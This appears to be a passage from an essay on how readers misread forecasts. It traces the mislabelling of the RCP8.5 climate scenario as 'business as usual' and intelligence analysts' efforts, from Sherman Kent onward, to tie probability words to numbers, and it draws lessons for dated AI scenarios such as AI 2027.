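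RCP8.5 was originally chosen as a high case. Climate modellers wanted pathways far enough apart to produce clearly different climates, and about nine in ten of the no-policy scenarios in the literature had lower forcing than RCP8.5. That share depends on which scenarios researchers had chosen to publish, so it doesn't mean RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of happening. But those scenarios gave no reason to think it was the most likely no-policy future.

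Detlef van Vuuren, who helped lead the design of the RCPs, told Hausfather that emissions get that high only when several factors push them up together, such as fast population growth and heavy use of coal. Many more combinations lead to a forcing of 6 or 7. Suppose that four independent factors are each as likely to push emissions up as down. The chance that all four push them up is 1 in 16, while the chance that two push up and two push down is 6 in 16. Real factors aren't independent, but middling totals are usually still more likely than extreme ones.

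In *RCP 8.5* (2011), Riahi, Rao and colleagues then called their scenario "a high-emission business as usual scenario". It combined high population growth with slow income growth, modest technological progress and no climate policy. They used the phrase to mean that it was one of the higher-emission scenarios among the many without climate policy, but a reader could easily think they meant that business as usual would lead to high emissions. Keywan Riahi later told Hausfather that the paper should have been clearer about this.

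The same paper also called RCP8.5 "a relatively conservative business as usual case", a phrase Kummer (2015) quoted in a blog post criticising how scientists used the scenario. "Conservative" referred to the paper's cautious assumptions about technological progress, which made the scenario's emissions higher. But people often use the word for an estimate that is more likely to be too low than too high, and a reader who took it that way would expect emissions to exceed RCP8.5.

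The misreading was more tempting because RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways whose underlying scenario had no climate policy. That made it the obvious choice for a researcher who wanted to compare a world with climate policy to one without it. RCP6.0 was close to some no-policy scenarios, but the model run behind it included climate policies. In 2010 Richard Moss and colleagues had warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline for the others, because each pathway assumed a different population, economy and set of technologies. Part of the difference between RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 therefore does not come from policy.

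Researchers who study the impacts of climate change, such as floods or poor harvests, still used RCP8.5 as a baseline. Hausfather reported that "hundreds of different papers" published after the IPCC's 2013 report called it business as usual. Pielke, a longtime critic of how scientists use the scenario, counted more than 2,600 studies published so far in 2026 that used RCP8.5 or a similar high-end scenario, and tens of thousands before that (*Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP*, 2026). His count includes every study that used such a scenario, not only those that called it business as usual, and many researchers had good reasons to use one.

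The effect of warming on, say, a fishery is much easier to see when there is a lot of warming, because natural variation hides less of it. In RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), Gavin Schmidt, the director of a NASA climate institute, gave other examples of why researchers use high-emissions scenarios. The IPCC wanted to describe a world 4°C warmer by averaging across many climate models, but only in the highest scenario did enough of the models reach that temperature. Ice-sheet researchers found that even with RCP8.5, none of their models melted Greenland's ice as fast as it was really melting. If a model responds too weakly, an exaggerated input may give a more realistic result.

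Studies like these need a high-emissions scenario, but it doesn't have to be a likely one. The mistake came when someone called the scenario "business as usual" in the abstract, or when a reader further removed from the research did so. Schmidt wrote that consultants and banks had used later climate projections "as if they were real predictions", and that people planning for climate change had often assumed particular pathways were the most likely.

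### Nobody needed the story

Most of the people who used RCP8.5 probably never read its story, so Morgan and Keith's worry that vivid storylines would carry readers away doesn't explain what happened to it. Climate modellers needed only the concentrations, and Schmidt acknowledged that how the world came to emit so much was a secondary concern for them. Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, told Hausfather that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers understood why the pathways had been developed.

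In 2017 the story behind the scenario changed almost completely, but the label stayed the same. RCP8.5 had assumed very high population growth and a fairly slow economy. Its successor, SSP5-8.5, assumed that population would peak in 2050 and then decline while the economy grew very fast. The two scenarios have little in common apart from heavy fossil fuel use and the 8.5 forcing level. Anyone who had expected RCP8.5 because they found its story convincing should have reconsidered when the story changed.

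Schneider's warning fits better. The scenarios came without probabilities, so readers supplied their own, and many had only the name "business as usual" to guide them. Experts would have argued about any probabilities. In 2019 Hausfather cited a forthcoming survey of energy experts that gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among the possible no-policy futures, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it by 2100 at 35%. These estimates differ widely and measure slightly different things, but readers who saw either one beside the scenario's name would have known that the experts didn't expect it.

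### Five times the coal

The most criticised assumption in RCP8.5 was about coal. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi pointed out that the scenario required the world to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century. They called this return to coal "exceptionally unlikely" and questioned whether there was enough recoverable coal to do it. In RCP8.5, people even turn coal into fuel for vehicles once the oil runs out. (Hausfather gave the increase as 6.5 times, for RCP8.5 and its successor together.)

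The high-emissions scenario seemed less strange in 2011. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, noted that global coal use had grown by nearly 50% in the previous decade and carbon dioxide emissions by 30%, while cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries. Growth in coal use then slowed sharply, and use roughly levelled off. The scenario had extended an unusual decade's trend to the end of the century. Shell's planners accused ordinary forecasters of doing much the same.

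### Was the world following RCP8.5?

Hausfather and Peters brought the criticism to a wide audience in a January 2020 commentary in Nature. They asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and estimated that existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100 rather than 4°C or 5°C. They also published a chart that labelled how likely each pathway was, using terms such as "highly unlikely", which was roughly what Schneider had wanted nineteen years earlier.

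Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues disagreed later that year. They added up all the carbon dioxide emitted since 2005 and found that RCP8.5 was the closest of the four pathways to the real total up to 2020. According to a summary by TABLE, a food and sustainability research group, it remained the closest up to 2030 under both existing and announced policies. By 2050 the expected total fell midway between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. Schwalm and his colleagues thought warming would probably release more carbon from nature and raise the total. They also argued that the scenario's emissions were still useful even if its account of society was unrealistic, according to the University of Hamburg's *RCP-8.5*.

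Comparing total emissions makes sense because warming depends mainly on cumulative emissions, but a total responds slowly when the trend changes. For example, two hypothetical pathways might both emit 555 billion tonnes over fifteen years. For the next ten years, one stays at 40 billion tonnes a year while the other climbs by a billion each year, from 40 to 49. In the final year, annual emissions are more than a fifth higher on the second pathway, yet the totals, 955 and 1,000 billion tonnes, differ by less than 5%. Someone looking only at the totals would conclude that the first pathway was still tracking the second. Real emissions have also flattened. McSweeney and colleagues reported that they roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have since been closer to RCP4.5.

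In a letter replying to Schwalm's team, Hausfather and Peters argued that the match depended heavily on emissions from land use, such as clearing forests. Land-use emissions had been higher than in RCP8.5 and made up for lower emissions from fossil fuels, which matter more to the scenario's later decades. Schwalm's team had a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 to study the climate of the 2030s, but it gave little support for treating the scenario as the expected climate of 2100, as many of the disputed papers had.

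The two sides also meant different things by "business as usual". Riahi's team meant a world without any climate policy. PCIC's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), a briefing from a Canadian climate research centre, uses the term for a world that keeps its current policies and adds little to them. The two meanings were nearly the same in 2000, but by 2020 many governments had climate policies, so a no-policy scenario no longer matched the real world.

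The University of Hamburg quotes the IPCC's 2022 conclusion that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring high-end risks but are not typical business-as-usual projections, and that nobody should present them as such. The phrase had been in circulation for eleven years by then.

### The scenario retires

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published seven replacement scenarios on 7 April 2026 in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 had "become implausible" because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and recent emissions had been lower. Their highest scenario, called High, was meant to be as high as plausible and assumes that governments undo their existing policies. Their lowest scenario is higher than the previous lowest because emissions didn't fall quickly after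 2020.

*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares the final versions with the old set. In High, the world emits 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. (Pierre Friedlingstein, one of the designers, put the older figure at about 100 billion in Science Feedback's *What is RCP8.5?*) The central estimate of warming by 2100 is 3.3°C in High, down from 4.7°C in SSP5-8.5.

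Several of the changes should make the old mistake harder to repeat. The scenarios have plain names such as High, Medium and Low instead of codes. Each includes some climate policy, so none can serve as the no-policy baseline.

However, Van Vuuren and colleagues again gave no probabilities, explaining that estimating them takes subjective choices on which researchers disagree. They defined "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they expected people to consider the scenarios at the edges of the range less likely than those inside it. Even the judgment of plausibility is conditional, because every scenario assumes that climate change does no damage to the economy. That assumption is hardest to accept in High, where the damage would be greatest.

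Medium seems the most likely scenario to be misread next. It keeps the policies of 2025 in place. In *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios*, van Vuuren told FactCheck.org that the world is now approximately following it. The designers wrote that nobody should consider it the "most likely" scenario. Readers who hear that it matches current policies, sits in the middle of the range and fits recent emissions will probably do so anyway, and they might be right.

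### "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

On 16 May 2026 Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on Truth Social and claimed that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that RCP8.5 was "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He presented this as proof that Democrats had spent fifteen years frightening Americans about climate change. The White House amplified the post, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Trump presumably meant the IPCC. Four days later, the IPCC said that it had not produced the paper, and that it neither runs climate models nor owns the scenarios it assesses. Scientists also objected to the word "wrong". The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told FactCheck.org that scenarios are "what-if" pictures of the future, not predictions. Van Vuuren said that considering a bad outcome doesn't make you wrong if it doesn't happen.

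That answer is correct about the scenario but leaves out part of its history. A projection isn't false just because its assumptions fail. But a paper that called RCP8.5 "business as usual" also claimed that those assumptions described where the world was heading, and that claim could be wrong. Most of the scientists who defended the scenario in 2026 had not mislabelled it themselves, though the public could hardly be expected to know that.

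The Trump administration had made a more accurate complaint a year earlier. In an executive order of May 2025, it accused federal agencies of using RCP8.5 misleadingly, described the scenario as a worst case that needed more coal than the world could probably recover, and noted that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely. That was close to what Ritchie, Hausfather and Peters had written. In his later post, Trump instead treated the scenario itself as a failed prediction, and used that failure to discredit concern about climate change as a whole.

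A 2025 Department of Energy report also portrayed high-end scenarios as failed predictions, according to a comment submitted on behalf of more than 85 scientists. The department had released the report to help justify repealing the finding on which US greenhouse gas regulation was based. The Environmental Protection Agency completed the repeal in February 2026 but said it no longer relied on the report. After Trump's post, the New York Post's editorial board called past climate warnings "overblown from the start". National Review's editors also treated the change as a defeat for "climate alarmism", but they admitted that the scientists' explanation could be read as a justification of climate policy. Their editorial is quoted in *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, by Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog.

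The scientists who wrote "business as usual" probably made their opponents' attacks easier and more convincing. But these opponents had attacked climate science long before RCP8.5 and would have found something else to use. In 2018, officials in the first Trump administration criticised a national climate assessment for relying on the most extreme scenario, although it had used several.

### Always unlikely, or made unlikely?

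People who agreed that the scenario should be dropped still disagreed about why. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". Chris Smith, a co-author of the new scenarios, credited action on emissions, saying "we've now made it an implausible future". Another co-author, Andrew King, took a similar view in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (2026).

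The two accounts are compatible, because "unlikely" and "implausible" mean different things. A scenario with, say, a 5% chance in 2011 and a 0.1% chance in 2026 would have been unlikely throughout and become implausible only later.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, tried to measure how much each explanation contributes. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C of warming by 2100, and current policies to about 2.8°C in the provisional figures they used, a difference of 1.7°C. All of that difference would be progress only if the world had been heading for RCP8.5. The average of published no-policy scenarios leads to about 3.5°C. On that basis, 1.0°C of the difference was never likely, and the remaining 0.7°C reflects cleaner technology and climate policy.

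This estimate is sensible but rough, because nobody can observe a world without climate policy and the average of a collection of scenarios is only a substitute. Many of the scenarios were written after renewable energy began to get cheaper, so they already include some of the progress, and 0.7°C may be too low. Climate Action Tracker, a group that follows governments' policies, lowered its projection by a full degree, from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. Not all of the progress is due to climate policy. Solar panels would probably have become somewhat cheaper anyway, although public research and subsidies in the United States, Germany, Japan and China greatly reduced the price.

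The passing of time also explains some of the change. Van Vuuren compared the scenarios to estimates of when a driver will arrive. At the start of the journey, a sensible estimate allows for a traffic jam. Halfway there, with clear roads, it no longer has to. The range of arrival times has narrowed at both ends, though the driver has made no mistake and done nothing clever. The world is fifteen years closer to 2100 than when RCP8.5 came out, so the range of scenarios would have narrowed somewhat whatever governments did.

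A supporter of climate policy who claims the whole 1.7°C as an achievement is therefore repeating the mistake of assuming that RCP8.5 was the expected future. Trump's post depends on the same assumption. The evidence best supports the view that the scenario was improbable when it appeared and that technology, policy and time have since made it very improbable.

### The worst case comes back in 2150

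Retiring an emissions pathway doesn't rule out the temperatures people associate with it. The climate may respond to greenhouse gases more strongly than expected, and warming doesn't stop in 2100. For the Medium scenario, Hausfather's central estimate is 2.9°C of warming in 2100, with a 5–95% range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C, and he estimates a one in four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150.

Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells used these results in a September 2026 New York Times essay that called "a new round of forecasts" alarming. In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) objected that there were no new forecasts, only projections that depend on their scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues had extended the emissions past 2100 by simple rules so that others could study slow processes such as melting ice sheets, and Pielke noted that they had not modelled society after that date. With its extension,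 High emits about as much by 2150 as RCP8.5 did by 2100, which Pielke saw as a way to covertly reintroduce the old scenario.

The essay did say that its odds came from modelling "today's policies and pathways", so careful readers could find the condition. But Pielke was right about the word "forecasts". The one in four chance of 4°C applies only if emissions follow Medium. An overall chance would also depend on how likely Medium and all its alternatives are, which the designers had declined to say. Hausfather had spent years explaining that people had mistaken a scenario for an expected future, but he co-wrote an essay that makes a similar mistake easy.

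### A pathway has no deadline

The history of RCP8.5 is only a partial guide to what may happen to dated AI scenarios, because its readers focused on a pathway rather than a date. They misunderstood what kind of scenario it was, and often how confident its authors were. But they had no date to misread, as readers of *AI 2027* did when they mistook the authors' most likely year for their median.

Real emissions drifted away from RCP8.5 over a decade, so no single day could show that the scenario had failed. In 2020, experts could still look at the same data and disagree about whether the world was on it. That is partly why the "business as usual" label lasted. The events in *AI 2027* are dated by month, so readers will be able to check them much sooner, though many will probably check only the year.

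The first people to misread RCP8.5 were also mostly scientists, in a neighbouring field, working from tables of data. They could have looked up what the scenario was meant to represent but had little reason to think they needed to.

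## What have intelligence services learned about readers of their estimates?

"Business as usual" misled people partly because authors and readers gave it different meanings. American intelligence analysts had run into the same problem sixty years earlier with a phrase in a report on Yugoslavia. Since then they have tried tables of odds and an official vocabulary, and researchers have compared how military officers and other officials respond to words and to percentages.

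### "A serious possibility"

In early 1951, US officials feared that the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had fallen out with Stalin. On 20 March, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint report on the danger, National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 29-51. CIA's *Yugoslavia*, a briefing from that spring, quotes the estimate's conclusions. The analysts could not tell whether the Kremlin had decided to attack, but they wrote that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility".

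*Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay Sherman Kent wrote for fellow intelligence officers in 1964, recounts how readers misunderstood an estimate that called an attack a "serious possibility". Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had reviewed the estimate. A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

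Kent then asked the other Board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. This shook him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. Some twenty experts had worked on the draft, and the Board and a committee of the agencies had approved it. Yet the Board members had not noticed that they disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not. The office had produced 29 estimates in five months, and Kent wondered how many of the others contained similar phrases.

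The agencies soon used the phrase again. CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (4 May 1951) reported new jet aircraft in the region and Bulgarian divisions near the Yugoslav border, and concluded that such developments gave "added emphasis" to the judgment that an attack was a serious possibility. A reader who had taken the phrase to mean 20% in March could not tell whether the analysts now meant 25% or 60%.

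Kent told the story thirteen years later, while arguing for a reform, so he may have remembered it as neater than it was. But a survey published alongside his essay supports the main point. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put odds on such phrases. For "serious possibility", the most common answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officers, but only about half of each group answered within ten points of their group's figure. Analysts agreed much more closely on "probably", with 90% of them answering within ten points of 75%.

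Policy officers generally gave the phrases lower odds than analysts did, as the State Department staff had, except for "serious possibility". Wark also asked what "next few years" meant. Only 34% chose the most popular answer, two to five years, while others chose two to four or two to three. Someone who writes that AGI will arrive "in the next few years" leaves readers to make the same choice.

### The invasion that didn't come

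Nobody invaded Yugoslavia in 1951. Kent's odds implied a 35% chance of a year without an attack, and even the Board member who put the chance of an attack at 80% left a 20% chance that there wouldn't be one. Events with those odds happen often, so the lack of an attack doesn't show that either of them was wrong.

The outcome is still weak evidence about who had the better figure. A year without an attack is four times as likely if the chance of an attack is 20% as if it is 80%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally credible should now favour the lower one by only four to one.

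As with any forecast, only a long run of judgments could settle the matter. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) notes that such runs are hard to assemble in national security, because important events are rare and officials seldom state explicit odds. Even with one, nobody could have scored "serious possibility", because it stood for anything from 20% to 80%.

Gregory Treverton chaired the National Intelligence Council, which now produces the estimates, in President Obama's second term. In *Writing Intelligible Intelligence*, Treverton (2019) recalls a worse example, an analysis of a foreign election that he read after the result was known. It contained so many hedges that he couldn't decide whether it had been right.

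A warning can also make the event it warns about more or less likely. By May 1951 the United States, Britain and France were discussing aid to Yugoslavia, and the president had announced a grant of $29 million. Stalin may never have intended to attack. But if Western support helped dissuade him, a sound estimate could have helped prevent an attack and later looked mistaken because none came.

### Kent's table

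Kent and a colleague on the Board, the lawyer Max Foster, decided to match words to odds. They first gave each of eleven phrases a number, but soon saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five bands.

| Wording | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
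| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

With this table, Kent would have had to call an attack on Yugoslavia "probable", while the colleague who put the chance at 20% would have had to write "probably not". They would have discovered that they disagreed about how likely the attack was before they could agree on a sentence. That might have made the table worth having even if no reader ever saw it.

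Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for things they could neither rule out nor put odds on, and he insisted that nobody modify the word. In a race with ten horses, he wrote, it is possible that any of them will win, "even the one with three legs". Adding "serious", as in "serious possibility", turned a word that means only "not impossible" into a vague statement of odds.

He also admitted, in a footnote, that the table worked badly for some important dangers. A 30% chance of something terrible matters a great deal, but a writer who calls it "improbable" will sound more dismissive than intended. Citrini would have had the same difficulty describing the 10–15% chance that van Geelen gave to an economic crisis. "Unlikely" is accurate, but it could suggest to readers that they can stop reading.

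### The poets

Some of Kent's colleagues liked the table enough to pin it to their office walls, and a few wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it. Kent called the opponents he took most seriously "poets", and counted himself among the "mathematicians".

The analysts Kent called poets believed that writing on speculative matters could convey only a general sense. One of them accused Kent of trying to give language "a bogus precision". They wanted to keep writing that something "may well" happen or was "distinctly possible", because they felt these phrases conveyed something that plain "possible" did not. Kent answered that the poets were using the phrases to hint at odds they had no evidence to support.

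Sherman Kent wanted intelligence analysts to agree on a vocabulary for probability, but the colleagues he called "poets" resisted. Their best argument was that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that those readers would not notice how carefully a "mathematician" like Kent chose his words. Kent agreed, and wrote "I deplore it." He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his colleagues one at a time.

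### Seven official bands

According to the National Intelligence University, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring reviewers to check whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty, and the agencies wrote this into their standards in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. It gives analysts two sets of words for seven bands of probability.

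| Permitted terms | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes the quality of their evidence and reasoning. An analyst could have excellent evidence that an election is a toss-up, or a single doubtful source suggesting that one side is 90% likely to win. Because "high confidence" sounds like "high probability", the standards forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

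Every product from Treverton's Council carried a legend translating words such as "probably" into percentages. He thought the legend was good discipline for the analysts, but doubted that any policy readers had ever looked at it. The analysts may not have used the official scale much either. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments estimated that only a tiny percentage used it, and proposed four broader bands. Both are insiders' impressions, and nobody seems to have counted how many readers consult the legend.

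The official definitions may be part of the problem. An official "likely" can mean 55%, but the most common answer among Wark's analysts was 70%. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood a vocabulary better when researchers had based it on how people already used the words.

### "Will"

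Analysts often use no qualifying word. Rachel Kesselman studied the key judgments of 120 National Intelligence Estimates, twenty from each decade since the 1950s, for a thesis described by the blog Sources and Methods (2008). The most common word for expressing an estimate was by far "will", which appeared 717 times. In Wark's survey, 91% of both analysts and policy officers thought "will" meant a chance of at least 90%, and it seems unlikely that the analysts were that sure every time they used it.

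Treverton once banned "probably" from *Global Trends*, the Council's public report on the long-term future, and told the writers to use "will" for anything likely and "won't" for anything unlikely. He wanted the Council's mistakes to be visible, so that people could ask why it had made them. *AI 2027* gives much the same reason for making concrete predictions.

Stating forecasts with "will" makes it easy to see which ones failed but hard to judge the forecaster, because readers are likely to count every failure as a mistake even if the odds behind the forecast were right.

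### Do numbers make officials reckless?

Many analysts have worried that a percentage would make officials too ready to act, because it looks more scientific than it is. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 students at two American military colleges and 3,017 people recruited online. Most of the students were US officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilian officials and foreign officers.

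In one experiment, participants read invented proposals, such as a raid to free three aid workers held by the Islamic State. Each participant was randomly assigned to see the odds in words or in numbers. In one version of the raid, the hostages were either "likely" or 65% likely to be at the suspected site, and if they were there, special forces were either "very likely" or 80% likely to bring them out alive. Participants then separately rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

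One group of 199 officials judged only this version. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and their support for waiting was 3.14 and 4.11. The other 208 officials also judged a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents, in versions with better and worse odds. Across all three proposals, numbers made no significant difference to their support for acting, although their support for the middle version of the raid was 0.92 points lower with numbers. Among the people online, average support was 0.45 points lower with numbers.

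Numbers therefore did not make people reckless. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is weaker, because it comes mainly from one story about hostages. More caution isn't always better, since hostages may die while officials wait.

Friedman and colleagues did not establish why numbers reduced support. The officials may have thought harder about the risks, or disliked basing decisions on figures. Numbers may also have let them combine the steps. The chance that the hostages are at the site and come out alive is 65% × 80%, or 52%. Readers can't multiply "likely" by "very likely", and a plan with those two labels sounds more likely to succeed than one with a 52% chance.

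The researchers then asked the 208 officials and 1,561 people online to give their own odds on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven set phrases. Those who used percentages did worse, with error scores 14% higher among officials and 11% higher online, because they gave more extreme answers. Converting the phrases into numbers in other ways roughly halved these gaps, and the more accurate half of participants showed no significant gap. Numbers may therefore help readers of an estimate but make its author, especially a careless one, more likely to sound too sure.

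But using words instead of numbers doesn't prevent overconfidence. Friedman's 2025 study collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. These were quick survey answers, mostly on points of fact, so they reflect officials' instincts rather than the quality of finished intelligence. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence did somewhat better.

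Friedman also found that officials tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement he showed them was true. He asked some for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than the Islamic State since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% rather than 100%. If the same thing happens with AI, people will rate AGI by 2030 as more likely when asked whether it will arrive by then than when asked whether it will arrive later.

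### False precision

The main objection to expressing likelihood in numbers is that they imply more knowledge than anyone has. In a leading textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal warns that they convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate explained that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages.

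One reply is that officials in the experiment who saw numbers did not treat the matter as settled and were, if anything, keener to wait for more information. Another is that even subjective numbers can contain information. If the difference between 60% and 75% were only noise, calling both "likely" would not reduce accuracy. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts about world politics and found that rounding them into a few broad categories made them less accurate.

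Vague words can also mislead readers. The same paper describes the Joint Chiefs of Staff's review of the CIA's plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The Joint Chiefs described the plan's chances as "fair", and others misunderstood the word. Sixteen years later, General David Gray, who worked on the review, still regretted that he had not insisted on figures.

Numbers can also show readers how much analysts disagree. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the suspected compound at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". Kent's Board had disagreed far more about Yugoslavia, but the State Department couldn't see this because it received only a single phrase.

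The objection is still right about figures such as 63%, which look like measurements. An author can avoid this by writing "about 60%" or "somewhere between 50% and 70%". But people who have to decide may not want a range. In *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate*, a paper from a research unit of Germany's foreign intelligence service, Jackisch (2026) assumes that they need "a single usable probability". It is also less clear that fine distinctions are worth making in forecasts of AGI. The 888,328 forecasts concerned questions that were soon settled, whereas nobody has a record of forecasting AGI that others could check.

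### From a phrase to a story

The case of NIE 29-51 shows that authors and readers, and even co-authors, can attach very different odds to the same words without noticing. It doesn't show that narratives cause this, because the State Department's planners had read a short, vaguely worded judgment with no story in it. The experiments by Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, who added a narrative to some of their intelligence reports, are better evidence about the effect of narratives.

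AI scenarios contain many phrases that Kent would have struck out. *AI 2027* called superintelligence by the end of the decade "strikingly plausible", which is vague in the same way as "serious possibility". Unlike Kent's Board, its authors had compared figures and knew that they disagreed. Their problem was closer to Treverton's, since many readers never saw the footnote with Kokotajlo's median.

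Kent once dealt with this problem more forcefully. His office had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The text contained warnings, but someone might separate the tables from it, so the office printed a notice in red across the tables telling readers not to use them for any purpose without the full warnings. Kent did not record whether readers complied. A scenario's author could likewise put the odds on the chart, so that a screenshot of the chart would include them.

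The State Department's chairman discovered the misunderstanding only because he knew Kent and happened to ask. Hardly any readers of an AI scenario can question its author, but a journalist who interviews the author can ask, as the chairman did, "What kind of odds did you have in mind?"

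## What happens to forecasters' credibility when a date slips or passes?

The odds an author had in mind also determine how much credibility the author should lose if the date passes and nothing happens. The loss should be very small if the author gave the event a 30% chance and large if the author called it almost certain. Readers who don't know the odds have to guess which applies.

### What a miss should cost

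Suppose forecaster A gives a 30% chance that an AI company will hand over its research to AI systems by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gives a 10% chance. A reader who finds them equally credible starts with odds of 1 to 1 on A against B. If 2027 ends without a handover, the reader should multiply these odds by the ratio of the chances A and B gave to that result, which is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the handover happens, the reader should multiply the odds by 0.3/0.1, or 3.

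| What the reader thinks A said | Odds on A if nothing happens | Odds on A if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.78 | 3 |
| 95% | 0.06 | 9.5 |

A therefore loses little credibility if 2027 passes without the event. It would take about nine such misses, on unrelated events, to lower the odds to around 0.1. But a reader who wrongly thought A had said 95% would lower the odds to 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, after a single miss. That is a fourteenth of the correct odds.

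The calculation only compares A with B, and both could be poor forecasters. The reader also has evidence besides the outcome. If A expected a handover because AI systems were doing longer tasks every few months, and that trend stopped in early 2027, the reader would learn more from the trend stopping than from whether the handover happened on time.

### A later date without a change of mind

A's date can also slip without A changing any opinion. The invented forecaster in the first section also gave a 30% chance by the end of 2027, with 10% on 2026 and 20% on 2027. The rest was 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029 and 45% on later or never, so the median was around the middle of 2029.

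If 2026 ends without a handover, the forecaster has to drop the 10% assigned to that year and scale up the remaining 90% proportionally to total 100%. This moves the median half a year later, to the end of 2029. If 2027 also passes without a handover, only 25 of the remaining 70 points fall before 2030, so the median moves to 2030 or later. A newspaper could report these shifts as two delays, even though the forecaster had learned only that the handover hadn't happened yet.

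Larger changes to a forecast date need a reason, such as new data. Readers should worry if a forecaster keeps making them in the same direction. Someone who expects to give a much later date next year should already have moved this year's.

### When the unlikely happens

Experiments on credibility suggest that readers respond to a forecast's wording as well as its odds. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2018), Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about an eruption at the fictional Mount Ablon. A volcanologist described the chance that lava would travel 3.5 km as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or as both, in either order. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how much they trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information. They rated the expert again after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

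Before the outcome, the format had made no reliable difference. Afterwards the expert lost credibility with every group, most with the word alone and least with the number alone. Putting the number in brackets after the word, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", still did significantly worse than the number alone. When the number came before the word, people judged the forecast significantly less wrong than with the word alone.

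An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so a single occurrence is weak evidence against the expert. The researchers think "unlikely" harms the expert's credibility more because it draws attention to the event not happening. In earlier studies, people who completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km" tended to choose a distance greater than any in the data they had just seen.

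The next experiment, with 243 people, used forecasts of a flood and a forest fire. An expert who said "10–30% likelihood" kept as much credibility as one who said "20%", and both kept more than one who said "unlikely". In the last experiment, 246 people saw only numerical forecasts, and narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference to credibility.

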